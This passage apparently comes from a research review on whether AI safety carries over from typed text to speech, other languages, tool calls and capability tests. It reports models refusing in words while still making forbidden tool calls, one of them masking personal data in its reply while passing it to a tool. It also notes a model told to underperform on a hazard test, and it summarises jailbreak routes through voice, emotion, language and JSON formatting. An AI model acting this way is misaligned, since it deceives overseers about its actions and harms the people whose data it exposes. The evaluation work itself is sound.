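When δ is small, both safety and weaknesses carry over from text to speech. With δ = 0.02, a model that gives unsafe answers to 2% of typed requests can do so for at most 12% of spoken ones, but a jailbreak that works on 80% of typed requests must also work on at least 70% of spoken ones. The carryover of jailbreaks is called the "alignment curse". Developers try to make speech and text produce the same internal states, and if they succeed, attackers can use a large stock of text jailbreaks in speech. In a pipeline with perfect transcription, δ = 0, and both safety and weaknesses carry over fully.

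A small δ limits the raw gap between the overall rates, but not the conditional bypass rate, because different requests could fail in speech than in text even if the two distributions were identical.

### How the limit compares with measurements

Chen and colleagues tested four open models and GPT-4o-audio on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a standard English test set, both typed and read aloud by a synthetic voice. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, answers to plain requests averaged 0.04 when the requests were typed and 0.05 when they were spoken. The share of answers without a standard refusal phrase rose from 10% for typed requests to 26% for spoken ones, so the models refused less often, but their answers were hardly more harmful.

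Three kinds of text jailbreak averaged between 0.71 and 0.87 when typed and between 0.45 and 0.70 when read aloud, so much of the weakness carried over to speech too. The researchers also estimated the KL divergence for two models. The limit applies to average scores between 0 and 1 as well as to rates.

| Model and jailbreak | Estimated KL | Largest gap allowed | Harm score, text | Harm score, speech | Actual gap |
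|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, A | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, B | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, C | 3.33 | no limit | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| InteractiveOmni, A | 3.40 | no limit | 0.83 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| InteractiveOmni, B | 3.13 | no limit | 0.94 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| InteractiveOmni, C | 3.37 | no limit | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.47 |

The results fit the theory, but a developer couldn't treat these estimates as a guarantee. The researchers compressed each internal state to 15 numbers before estimating the divergence, which can hide differences and make δ look smaller than it is. Attackers can also alter the sound to make the spoken and typed states differ more, in which case a low rate in text doesn't guarantee a low rate in speech.

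### Plain requests in speech

In *VoxSafeBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) also found that refusals of openly harmful requests carry over well from text to speech. In six of the seven models tested in both forms, the English refusal rate changed by less than 3 percentage points between text and clear speech. In the seventh, Gemini 3 Pro, it rose from 82.5% to 92.1%. But Gemini 3 Pro leaked private credentials, such as account numbers, in 78% of spoken requests, compared with 24% of typed ones, so a finding about one kind of harm may carry over to speech while a finding about another doesn't.

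*Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) found only small differences in toxicity between answers to audio and answers to text. Phi-4 was more toxic in response to audio, and Qwen2-Audio was more toxic in response to text.

Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2026) got a less reassuring result with real voices in *RedVox*, which tested eight models on dangerous requests and on stereotypes about social groups. Harmful or borderline answers were most common with speech, although each recording came with a typed follow-up question, so the test doesn't cover requests made entirely by voice. Most of the open models also did worse when a typed request came with a recording of silence or background noise, which raised Voxtral's share of harmful or borderline answers by up to 20 percentage points.

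### Other languages and accents

Few developers publish safety evidence for speech in languages other than English. Of the 38 speech models that Savoldi and colleagues reviewed, 11 had documented safety tests with a stated language, and only three of those had been tested in a language besides English.

In one test, 5.1% of answers were unsafe in English, compared with 10.0% in French, German, Italian and Spanish, all high-resource languages. Voxtral's rate was 14% in English and 28% in Spanish and French. GPT-realtime-2, OpenAI's voice model, gave unsafe answers only about 1% of the time, but another 10% of its answers were harmless because it had misunderstood the request.

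*SpeechJBB* (Ceccatelli, Jeon and Adelani, 2026) tested nine models on spoken requests in the same five languages and on sentences that mix two of them.

| Average of nine models | One language | Mixed with English | Mixed without English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 81.5% | 79.3% | 69.8% |
| Off-topic answer | 2.0% | 3.7% | 9.3% |
| Harmful answer | 16.4% | 17.0% | 20.9% |

Mixing in English made little difference. Without English, refusals fell by about 12 points, but off-topic answers increased more than harmful ones. Ceccatelli and colleagues argue that poor comprehension doesn't explain the harmful answers, since some of the models that understood speech best were among the easiest to jailbreak. Poor comprehension probably does explain many of the off-topic answers. SALMONN, an older open model, gave fewer harmful answers to mixed speech than to speech in one language.

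The evidence on accents is mixed. In *Multilingual and Multi-Accent Jailbreaking of Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2025) tested synthetic accents and distorted sound. Jailbreak success rates rose by as much as 57 points, for a Kenyan accent with added reverberation on one model. That figure is a poor estimate of the risk from an ordinary speaker's accent, because it is the worst result from a search for failures and combines an accent with a distortion. Savoldi and colleagues compared recordings of native and non-native English speakers and found negligible differences for most of the models they tested. The largest difference was for GPT-realtime-2, which gave non-native speakers more irrelevant but harmless answers.

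### Emotion, age and background sound

Typed tests can't measure the effect of how a person speaks. In *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2025) had a synthetic voice read 520 harmful requests in a neutral tone and in five emotions, each at three intensities, while keeping the words and the speaker the same. Of the ten models tested, six were less safe on average in speech than in text, and four were safer.

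| Unsafe-response rate | Typed | Neutral voice | Worst emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.4% (sad) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.4% | 3.1% | 4.8% (disgusted) |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 1.2% | 3.3% | 8.0% (angry) |
| SALMONN-13B | 48.5% | 72.9% | 81.0% (disgusted) |

No single emotion was the worst for every model, so adding one angry voice to a test isn't enough to cover emotion. Feng and colleagues also report that most models were least safe at medium intensity, but this was clearly true of only five of the ten. MiniCPM's problem was almost entirely with intense anger, at 16.9% compared with 3.5% for mild anger.

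The voice can also make a harmless request risky. If a child asks aloud how to use a power drill, the model should probably say that an adult ought to help, though the same question typed would need only an answer. Wang and colleagues tested such cases in English and Chinese, after reminding the models that the voice and background might matter. They counted a response as aware only if it mentioned the cue in the audio and then warned the user or declined. They also asked each model directly about the cue, and repeated the requests with the cue written out.

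| Gemini 3 Pro | Aware response | Identified the cue when asked | Aware response with the cue in writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slurred speech | 76% | 93% | 92% |
| Child in the background | 43% | 85% | 75% |
| Child speaking | 40% | 83% | 85% |
| Angry speaker | 16% | 64% | 32% |

Gemini could usually identify a child's voice and respond suitably when a written note described one, but it often failed to adjust its response to the voice alone. Qwen3-Omni identified the child 90% of the time but took the child into account in its response only 0.5% of the time. For angry voices, even a written note improved Gemini's responses only a little. Most of the voices were synthetic, but human recordings of some of the same scripts changed the average results by at most about 3 points.

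When audio contains several speakers, a model may follow the wrong one. When a harmful instruction played beneath a harmless question, models gave unsafe answers about 5–15% of the time. In roughly half to four-fifths of those cases, depending on the model, the same model had responded safely when it heard the harmful instruction alone.

Background sound can also show that an alarming request is harmless. *AOR-Bench* (2026) uses recordings of such requests to measure over-refusal (refusing harmless requests), which a model can avoid only by taking the background into account.

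An attacker can repeat a request in many different voices. In *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, Feng, Liang and colleagues (2026) found that ten open models gave unsafe answers to 7.1% of plain spoken requests. The rate rose to 45.8% when they tried each request in several versions, varying the language, accent, emotion, age, gender and speed, and counted it as a success if any version worked. Varying the recording, such as its pitch, noise and echo, gave a rate of 22.3%. Both higher figures are pooled rates, like the 79% figure for GPT-4. Eight independent attempts with a 7.1% chance each would succeed at least once about 45% of the time, even if changing the voice had no effect.

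### Turning recognised risk into refusal

*AEGIS* (Liao, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) examined six open audio models that had given harmful answers to spoken jailbreaks. A simple classifier could still tell harmful recordings from harmless ones using the models' internal states in the middle and late layers, yet the probability of a refusal word stayed close to zero. Some text models similarly detect harm in another language without refusing.

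The models may not use that information, though. Foo and Lee could separate harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly at an early layer of Qwen2.5-Omni, but removing the direction that separated them at that layer barely affected the model's tendency to refuse. The classifier may also have picked up on differences in sound or wording between the jailbreaks and the harmless recordings.

AEGIS uses a small network to read the state in a middle layer and estimate the risk as a number between 0 and 1. If the risk is above a threshold, small trained additions to the later layers push the model towards refusal, in proportion to the estimate. The original model stays unchanged.

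AEGIS lowered the average unsafe-response rate across the six models and three sets of audio jailbreaks from 17.9% to 0.4%. When Liao and colleagues left the tested set out of training, the average fell to 2.6%, but Voxtral still gave unsafe answers to 10.3% and 13.2% of the requests in two of the sets. The researchers did not test attacks designed to defeat AEGIS.

AEGIS also increases over-refusal. On a test that deliberately uses harmless spoken requests that sound dangerous, refusals rose by an average of 6.3 points, from 16.9% to 23.2%. The increase ranged from 0.5 points for VITA-1.5 to 10.4 for Gemma 4, whose rate almost doubled. Liao and colleagues call the increase marginal, but a voice assistant that refuses nearly a quarter of such requests would frustrate many users. The risk estimate limits the increase by letting AEGIS apply its additions selectively. In Qwen2-Audio, over-refusal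 rose by 5.3 points with selective use, compared with 21.9 when the additions were applied to every request.

Transcribing the recordings first was a much less consistent defence. For Qwen2-Audio, it cut the rate of unsafe answers from 42.5% to 3.2% on jailbreaks spread across several speakers, but raised it from 16.7% to 31.1% on another set that included disguised requests. Developers who switch between a direct audio model and a transcription pipeline therefore need to repeat the safety tests, even if the underlying language model stays the same.

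## Code and tool calls

A chat model usually writes text for a person to read, but it can also write code and tool calls that software may run. In an example from *Tool Specifications Matter* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a tool called `get_weather` takes a city and a temperature unit. If someone asks how warm it is in Oslo, the model can write the call `get_weather(city="Oslo", unit="celsius")`. The software runs the call and returns the result to the model, which then writes its reply. Developers call a model an agent when it works this way, often making many calls in a row.

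Some tools transfer money or open patients' records. The software that runs them acts on the call and ignores any text around it, which is why code and tool calls count as separate modalities. If a model requests a patient's records and then writes that it can't help, a tester who reads only the reply would record a refusal, even though the software has already opened the records.

### Declining in words while making the call

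In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) scored a model's words and its tool calls separately in the same run. They gave six models mock tools in six fields: pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and IT infrastructure. In each field, they made seven requests for forbidden data or actions, five of them with jailbreak wording.

Fixed rules identified forbidden calls, so the scoring didn't depend on a judge model. Text patterns such as "I cannot" identified refusals in the model's final message. A run counted as a GAP case if the model attempted a forbidden call but its final message contained a refusal and none of the personal data planted in the tools.

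The researchers also varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. One version was neutral, one told the model to check that each call was authorised, and one encouraged it to use tools.

| Model | Forbidden call, neutral prompt | Forbidden call, safety prompt | GAP case, neutral prompt | GAP case, safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20% | 5% | 2% | 1% |
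| GPT-5.2 | 69% | 27% | 21% | 7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 67% | 43% | 4% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 79% | 62% | 4% | 7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 70% | 36% | 8% | 6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 77% | 40% | 7% | 4% |

Most forbidden calls came without any refusal, but models sometimes declined in words and attempted a forbidden call anyway. With the prompt that encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 declined in 266 runs and attempted a forbidden call in 211 of them (79%). Claude did so in 7% of the runs in which it declined.

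These figures probably overstate how often a model's words contradict its actions. In a third of the runs, software blocked forbidden calls and notified the model. A model that then wrote "I cannot access these records" may only have been reporting the block. The published rates imply about 1,000 GAP cases in total, only 511 from the two-thirds of runs without blocking, so GAP cases were about twice as common in runs with blocking. Even without blocking, a model might have opened the records, noticed that they were sensitive and declined to pass them on. The access would still be forbidden, but the model would not have refused to do something and then done it anyway.

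Some runs show a clear contradiction between a model's text and its tool calls. GPT-5.2 sometimes wrote "[REDACTED]" in its reply while putting the real personal data into a tool call. In one run, Claude recognised an attempt to manipulate it but still tried to read four passwords and keys, reasoning that the tools' own access controls would determine whether it could.

Cartagena and Teixeira say Claude led mainly because it avoided tools. Claude made no calls in 74% of runs with the neutral prompt, and among runs with at least one call, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11–24% of the time. But a model that properly declines a forbidden request also makes no call, so counting only runs with calls leaves out many of the runs in which Claude behaved well.

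Blocking had no detectable effect on how often models attempted forbidden calls, but it reduced the share of runs in which personal data reached the reply, by 6 to 31 percentage points with the neutral prompt.

### The same request in chat and with tools

GAP cases occur within a single run, but testing whether a model's refusal in chat carries over when it has tools requires comparing separate runs. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,304 prompts in matched sets of three: one for plain chat, one with tools, and one with tools and added pressure or jailbreak wording. Of these sets, 384 were harmful. They covered finance, healthcare, education and law.

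The researchers tested five open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Twenty fixed rules flagged unsafe tool calls, such as one that requested protected health data or filled in an approval field with words like "skip approval". The last two columns of the table show conditional bypass rates for tools instead of for another language.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call, all requests | Unsafe call after chat refusal | Unsafe call after chat refusal, with pressure |
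|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 54% | 52% | 66% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 35% | 29% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 29% | 23% | 23% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 17% | 13% | 11% |
| Command-R-7B | 67% | 11% | 10% | 10% |

A model's refusal in chat was only weak evidence that it would not carry out the same request with tools. Qwen made unsafe calls for 54% of all harmful requests and for 52% of those it had refused in chat. Command-R called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe, so its low rates of unsafe calls are not evidence of good judgement.

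Gupta and colleagues then looked for a cause inside the models. They measured each prompt's score along a refusal direction, as researchers have done across languages. In four of the five models, all except Llama, the score was lower with tools than in chat. In all five, a lower score predicted an unsafe tool call.

If the lower score caused the unsafe calls, restoring it to its chat value should prevent them. Restoring it reversed only 13% of unsafe calls in Llama, 20% in Mistral, 24% in Qwen and 34% in Command-R. In Gemma it reversed 90%, but Gemma had made only about 40 unsafe calls. In every model, most reversals happened because the model stopped calling tools, not because it made a safer call.

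The weakened signal probably causes some of the unsafe calls, but not most of them. The test may underestimate its role, because the researchers may not have found the right direction in every model. In Qwen and Gemma, removing the direction they found led to more refusals, not fewer. Prompt wording could matter too, since only the tool versions named specific tools.

Another way to look for a shared cause is to train a model to refuse in text and see whether its tool calls change. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, did this with seven open models of 3 to 12 billion parameters that could fetch a web page with a tool. Before training, 33.6% of the models' calls for harmful requests came with a written refusal in the same turn, so those refusals can't have been reactions to a blocked call or to the contents of the page.

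The researchers trained each model on 80 written refusals and 80 ordinary answers, none of which involved tools. Tool calls in response to harmful requests fell by 20 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B, 55 in Hermes-3 and 62 in Mistral-Nemo, and these models still made at least 95% of the harmless calls. The training damaged ordinary tool use in the other four models, so their results are hard to interpret. The study is a pilot with one training run per model, but it suggests that refusals learned in text can partly carry over to tool calls.

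A model can still give harmful answers without making the call. Before training, Mistral-7B fetched the page for only 8% of harmful requests but gave harmful answers to 67%, mostly from its own knowledge. A tester who counted only the harmful answers that followed a call would have missed nearly all of them.

### How much depends on the set-up

These gaps may come from how testers write prompts and describe tools rather than from tool use itself, and the GAP results partly support this. Replacing the prompt that encouraged tool use with the safety prompt cut GPT-5.2's rate of forbidden calls from 84% to 27%, and Claude's from 26% to 5%. Gupta and colleagues also found that a safety prompt helped, though more in some models than in others. Compared with a neutral prompt, it cut the rate of unsafe calls after a chat refusal from 25% to 3% in Gemma, but only from 63% to 39% in Qwen.

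In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of tools from that of prompts. They sent 11 multimodal large language models (MLLMs) harmful requests that combined text and images, with and without tools for zooming in, labelling objects, reading text and running code. With tools, every model refused less often on all three test sets. The average drop ranged from 2.3 percentage points for GPT-5.4 to 12.6 for GLM-5V-Turbo.

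For five commercial models, the researchers varied the tools and the prompt independently.

| Failed to refuse | No tools | Tools | Effect of tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompt | 22.0% | 25.8% | +3.8 points |
| Structured prompt | 22.1% | 26.3% | +4.2 points |

The style of the prompt made almost no difference, so it can't explain the effect of tools. The tools' output doesn't seem to explain it either, because models failed to refuse about as often with a fake zoom tool that returned the original image as with a real one. The effect also appeared outside the researchers' own set-up. Google's agentic version of Gemini 3 Flash failed to refuse 48% of the time, compared with 33% for the ordinary version.

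Takehi and colleagues suspect that the original request gets lost as tool results accumulate. When they repeated the request and image just before the final answer, every model they tested refused more often, though the increases were modest. They scored written answers rather than actions, so their results don't measure how often these models would make a forbidden tool call.

The format of tool descriptions seems to greatly affect how often a small open model refuses harmful requests. Pan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 58% of harmful requests in chat but only 3% of the same requests in an agent set-up, which added a role, instructions for using tools, and descriptions of the tools. Developers usually write these descriptions in JSON, a format that arranges information in labelled fields for software to read.

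The researchers measured how well a refusal direction computed from chat prompts separated harmful from harmless requests. The table shows the chance that a random harmful request scored above a random harmless one.

| Llama-3.1-8B | Separation |
|---|---|
| Plain chat | 93% |
| Chat with a prompt as long as the agent's | 92% |
| Agent with tool descriptions in JSON | 74% |
| Same descriptions as plain text | 89% |
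| JSON with the meaningful words replaced by nonsense | 78% |

Most of the drop comes from the JSON format rather than the length of the prompt or the meaning of the descriptions. Pan and colleagues suggest that training teaches models to treat JSON descriptions as a cue to act.

The safeguard SafeKeep builds on this finding. The model first judges a request with the tools described in plain text. If it judges the request safe, it receives the usual JSON descriptions and can make calls. Across four models, the average refusal rate on harmful tasks rose from 24% to 71% with SafeKeep, and to 45% when the check used JSON descriptions instead. GPT-5.4-mini was an exception, refusing more harmful tasks with the JSON check (66%) than with the plain-text one (57%).

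The set-up therefore does affect the size of the gap, sometimes greatly. But every agent has some set-up, and a refusal rate from plain chat may not hold for any agent. Reports of findings about tool calls should specify the model, the system prompt and the format of the tool descriptions. *AgentBoundary* (2026) sets a stricter standard for comparisons by using runnable versions of a task that keep the same workflow and vary only the conditions that matter for safety.

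### Requests in code and fixed formats

Researchers noticed early on that refusals could fail when a request looked like a programming task. *SpecCloak* (2026), which studies harmful requests written as engineering specifications, cites earlier experiments including CodeAttack (2024), which used code completion, and QueryAttack (2025), which used a structured query language. Cartagena and Teixeira cite two early results on tools. In one, forcing models to call a function produced jailbreak success rates above 90%. In the other, a web-browsing agent based on GPT-4o attempted 98 of 100 harmful tasks after people had reworded the requests, although the model refused them in chat. Those figures describe much older models, and the GAP results show that behavior varies widely across newer models and system prompts.

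A fixed format can also make a model refuse more. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026), in *IndicJR*, tested 12 models in 12 South Asian languages, once with free-text answers and once with answers in JSON, where the models had to choose between "refuse", "comply" and "abstain". On harmless tasks, GPT-4o refused 65% of the time in JSON and Llama 3.3 70B refused 92% of the time, but neither model ever refused in free text.

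Pattnayak and Chowdhuri conclude that format rules inflate refusals without stopping jailbreaks, but they tested jailbreak wording on harmless tasks based on Wikipedia text. Even in JSON, the models complied with between 51% and 98% of these tasks, and doing so caused no harm. The reported jailbreak success of nearly 100% in free text likewise mostly shows models doing harmless work. When languages were written in Latin letters instead of their own scripts, average compliance in JSON fell from 76% to 42%, which for harmless tasks is a loss of usefulness rather than a gain in safety.

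The test also included only five openly harmful requests per language without jailbreak wording. In free text, models failed to refuse 12–21% of these. In JSON, the researchers instead counted answers that contained forbidden terms or planted markers, and found them in about 2% or fewer for ten of the twelve models. These measures aren't comparable, so the study is weak evidence about whether a format prevents harm, though it is good evidence that a format can raise refusal counts.

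JSON lowered refusals in one study, where it described tools, and raised them in the other, where it structured the answer. This is probably because a list of tools makes the model more likely to act, while an answer field with "refuse" as an option makes it more likely to refuse. A tester who requires JSON answers to make grading easier may therefore change the refusal rate that the test is meant to measure.

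### Agents in other languages

People also give agents instructions in languages other than English. For *MAPS*, Hofman, Brokman and colleagues (2025) translated 805 tasks from four English tests into 11 languages, mostly well-resourced ones such as German, Chinese and Spanish. One test measures security by trying to make an agent misuse its tools. The others measure performance on everyday assistant tasks, mathematics and software repair. Within each test, the researchers used the same agent, model and tools in every language, so differences in set-up can't explain the gaps in results between languages.

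| Result | English | Average of 11 other languages | Other languages, translated into English first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 32.7% | 47.3% | 40.4% |
| Assistant tasks solved | 47.4% | 35.8% | 42.0% |

Performance fell by only 0.1 percentage points in mathematics and 1.3 in software repair. The four tests originally used different models, but the pattern was the same when Hofman and colleagues ran them all on GPT-5-mini. They attribute the pattern to how much of each task is in ordinary language, since equations and code stay the same in translation. This explanation is plausible, but four tests are too few to establish it. The stable results also concern ordinary programming work, so they don't show that a model would treat harmful programming requests alike in every language.

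The size of the security gap depended on the model. It was 14.6 points for GPT-5-mini and 8.8 for Qwen-2, an older open model.

Translating the requests back into English before the agent read them removed about half of GPT-5-mini's gap, leaving 8 points. The agent was then reading English, so the remaining gap more likely comes from wording that changed during two rounds of translation. Native speakers judged that about 6% of the translated tasks they checked were no longer clear enough to answer with confidence. Hofman and colleagues instead take the remaining gap as a sign of deeper limits in how agents reason across languages. Letting the agent decide whether to translate helped less, with 43.3% of attacks succeeding.

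## Whether harmful-capability scores carry over

A model's refusal rate and its score on a harmful-capability evaluation can suggest opposite conclusions about its risk, because the first measures what the model agrees to do and the second measures what it could help someone do. The *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, includes a test in which models try to design genetic sequences that get past DNA sellers' screening systems. The launch version of GPT-5.6 Sol refused the task outright, while a version without trained refusals got the highest score that SecureBio had recorded.

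Someone who saw only the refusals could wrongly conclude that the model lacked the ability. The same mistake is possible when a model is tested in another language. A model that does badly on a biology test in Khmer may lack the knowledge, but it may also have misread the questions, struggled to write the answers or refused to give them.

### Why a score is a lower bound

OpenAI describes its capability results as a lower bound, because better prompts, further training, more time or different tools could bring out abilities that a test missed. Changing the instructions can also be enough to hide knowledge, as when OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%.

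Refusals also lower scores. Astra scored 63.3% on OpenAI's set of 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical know-how behind biological threats, or 90.0% when OpenAI counted refusals and partial, cautious answers as correct. Astra crossed OpenAI's 80% threshold for concern only when those responses were counted as correct.

Other testers handle refusals differently. SecureBio leaves refused questions out of its scores for Astra. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards. Several of the card's biology scores come from a "helpful-only" version trained without safeguards, which still refused occasionally.

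The choice of rule could decide which language looks more dangerous. Suppose a model refuses 10 of 100 questions in English and 40 in another language, L, and gets 60% of the rest right in both. (The numbers are invented.)

| Rule | English | L |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals count as wrong | 54% | 36% |
| Refusals count as right | 64% | 76% |
| Refusals left out | 60% | 60% |

The model looks less capable in L under the first rule, more capable under the second and equally capable under the third. The third is the fairest if the refused questions are about as hard as the others. But models probably refuse the most dangerous questions most often, and those may be harder. Testing a helpful-only version of the model in both languages largely avoids the problem.

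### How developers test for dangerous capabilities

The simplest tests are multiple-choice. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) tests knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber attacks. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) describes a scoring method in which the tester takes the option to which the model assigns the highest probability. The model therefore can't refuse, but it only has to recognise the right answer, which is easier than writing a usable explanation.

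Troubleshooting tests are closer to real work. The model is given a description of a laboratory experiment that went wrong and has to suggest what to change. To test cyberattack ability, developers give the model tools and a target to break into. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) used several such tests on four open models.

| Test | What the model does | Result |
|---|---|---|
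| WMDP, cyber questions | Picks an answer | Four open models: 61–71% |
| Virology troubleshooting, 322 questions | Picks every true statement about an experiment | GPT-6 Astra: 56%; Claude Mythos 5.1: 58%; human experts: 22% |
| Cybench, 40 challenges | Solves problems from hacking competitions | Four open models: 18–28% solved |
| Hack The Box, 10 machines | Breaks into a practice computer | Four open models: none fully compromised |

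Meta gave the models ten attempts at each hacking task and counted the task as solved if any attempt succeeded. Even so, it may have underestimated gpt-oss-120b, which sometimes described a solution in general terms without carrying out the steps. Meta calls these responses "soft refusals". Meta also notes that none of its tests simulated a whole company network, with many connected machines and active defences.

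Unlike automated tests, trials with people can measure whether someone can put a model's answers to use. Anthropic had experts and non-experts work with its model on scenarios for biological and chemical attacks. Reviewers rated the plans from one group, science and engineering fellows on Anthropic's staff, as only marginally feasible because of gaps in the laboratory procedures and logistics. Anthropic also found that experienced users tended to catch the model's errors, while others carried them forward.

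### The languages and images behind the scores

Neither OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra nor Anthropic's for Mythos 5.1 names the language of its biology tests, and OpenAI's doesn't name one for its main hacking tests either. The tests were presumably in English. Neither developer reports how the biology scores change in another language, so these documents don't show whether those scores carry over.

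Images get slightly more attention. Some of the virology questions that both developers use include a picture. But each developer publishes only an overall score, so outsiders can't tell whether the models did better or worse on the questions with pictures. Even separate scores wouldn't show whether the pictures themselves made a difference, since those questions may be harder for other reasons. A tester would need two versions of the same question, one with the picture and one with its content in words. Meta excluded tasks with images.

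Gaps in language coverage may matter less for cyberattack than for biology, because much of the material is code. Hofman and colleagues found that translation hardly affected software repair in tests that left the tools and documents mainly in English. Applying that result to attacks is an inference.

### What general knowledge tests suggest

Anthropic tests its models' general knowledge in many languages. Fable 5.1 averaged 94.0% on a multiple-choice test in 42 languages, including Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa, and 93.0% on a test of culturally specific knowledge in English and ten Indian languages. A model that can answer school and university questions in Igbo can probably answer many questions about dangerous biology in Igbo too. This is an inference from general to hazardous knowledge, but for the strongest models it seems safer than assuming the opposite.

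The average could still include a weak language. If the model scored 95% in 41 of the 42 languages, it could score 53% in the last without changing the average. Multiple-choice tests also don't measure how well a model writes in a language, and Anthropic says that the quality of Claude's output varies by language.

Older models did much worse on questions about local matters. *MultiLoKo* (Hupkes and Bogoychev, 2025) contains 500 locally relevant questions in each of 31 languages, with human translations into and out of English. None of the 11 models tested did well, and their ability to answer a question depended substantially on its language. For the best models, using questions translated from English instead of local ones changed the score by more than 20 points in some languages. A hazardous-knowledge test translated from English could be similarly misleading about what a model knows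 from local sources.

Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence, in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, that a model can have knowledge that is hard to elicit. They taught models from three open families new facts in one language at a time, then measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Language of question | Language of answer | Increase in probability |
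|---|---|---|
| Same as training | Same as training | 0.82 |
| Different | Same as training | 0.47 |
| Different | Different | 0.09 |

More than half of the increase remained when only the question changed language, but almost all of it disappeared when the answer had to change too. So a low score on questions and answers in L may be a poor guide to what the same model could reveal if asked in L and answering in English. The drop may be exaggerated, because the measure gives credit for only one fixed wording of each correct answer.

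### Removing knowledge in one language

Some developers and researchers try to lower a model's dangerous capabilities by "unlearning", which is further training meant to remove particular knowledge. Researchers usually test the result in the language they used for the removal. If the knowledge survives in other languages, a low capability score in the tested language won't carry over.

Skow and colleagues tested this on a large scale, with 174 combinations of language and script. They removed invented and biographical facts in one language, stopped once the facts were almost gone there, and then asked about them in the other languages. They compared each model with a reference model that had never learned the facts:

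access left = (p after removal − p of reference model) ÷ (p before removal − p of reference model)

Here p is the probability of the correct answer. If it was 0.90 before removal, 0.30 afterwards and 0.10 in the reference model, then 0.20/0.80, or 25%, of the access is left. (These numbers are invented.)

| Removal method | Removed in the original language | Removed in other languages, average | Other languages with at least 90% removed | Access left in the worst language |
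|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 99.7% | 110.5% | 71.1% | 26.2% |
| SimNPO | 97.2% | 81.8% | 30.0% | 49.2% |
| RMU | 100.2% | 63.5% | 18.0% | 75.4% |

RMU, which disrupts a model's internal activations on the unwanted topic, appeared to work perfectly in the original language but left three-quarters of the model's access to that knowledge in the language where it worked worst. GradDiff carried over to other languages much better, but a figure above 100% means it made the correct answers less probable than in a model that had never seen them. Most of the languages where removal worked worst were low-resource, though Russian and Chinese were often among them.

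A model may still recall a removed fact when the question is written in a different script. In one example, Skow and colleagues removed a fact using Hindi questions in Latin letters. The probability of the correct answer fell from 0.538 to below 0.001 when the question was in Latin letters, but only from 0.984 to 0.955 when the same question was in the usual Hindi script.

*Multilingual Amnesia* (2026) tested the other direction, with removal in various languages and questions in English. The correct answers had a probability of 0.98 before removal and 0.09 in a model that had never learned them. Removal in English lowered the probability to 0.00, but removal in Korean lowered it only to 0.29, in French to 0.32 and in Hindi to 0.78. French is much closer to English than Korean is, so similarity between languages doesn't fully explain the pattern. Similarity does seem to help in general, since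 *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) found that forgetting often spread between closely related languages and weakened across scripts.

Earlier studies reviewed in *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) typically found that removing knowledge in English had limited effects in other languages. But in *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026), one simple method removed the facts almost completely in every language tested when applied in English or Japanese, though not when applied in Arabic. The paper attributes some of the forgetting across languages to broad damage to the model's knowledge. In *Multilingual Amnesia*, removal in English also lowered the probability of correct answers about facts the model was supposed to keep, from 0.98 to 0.74. Removal that works in every language may therefore also erase useful knowledge.

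None of these results is about weapons. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) comes closer. It tested a version of Zephyr, a small open model, on translated biology questions after researchers had tried to remove its hazardous knowledge with RMU, an unlearning method. Accuracy doubled on one set of questions in Hindi and tripled on another in Telugu. The share of questions the model answered equals its overall accuracy divided by its accuracy on the questions it answered.

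| Zephyr after RMU | Overall accuracy | Questions answered (calculated) | Accuracy when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set, original | 14.6% | 37% | 39.1% |
| First set, Hindi | 29.3% | 91% | 32.1% |
| Second set, original | 9.7% | 25% | 38.6% |
| Second set, Telugu | 29.8% | 96% | 31.2% |

Zephyr answered far more questions in translation, but a smaller share of its answers were right. If its accuracy stayed the same on the questions it had already been answering, it got only 27–29% of the additional ones right, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. So translation seems to have made Zephyr answer again without recovering much of the removed knowledge. Hindi and Telugu were also the most effective of the changes tried on these sets, and selecting the largest effects tends to exaggerate the increase.

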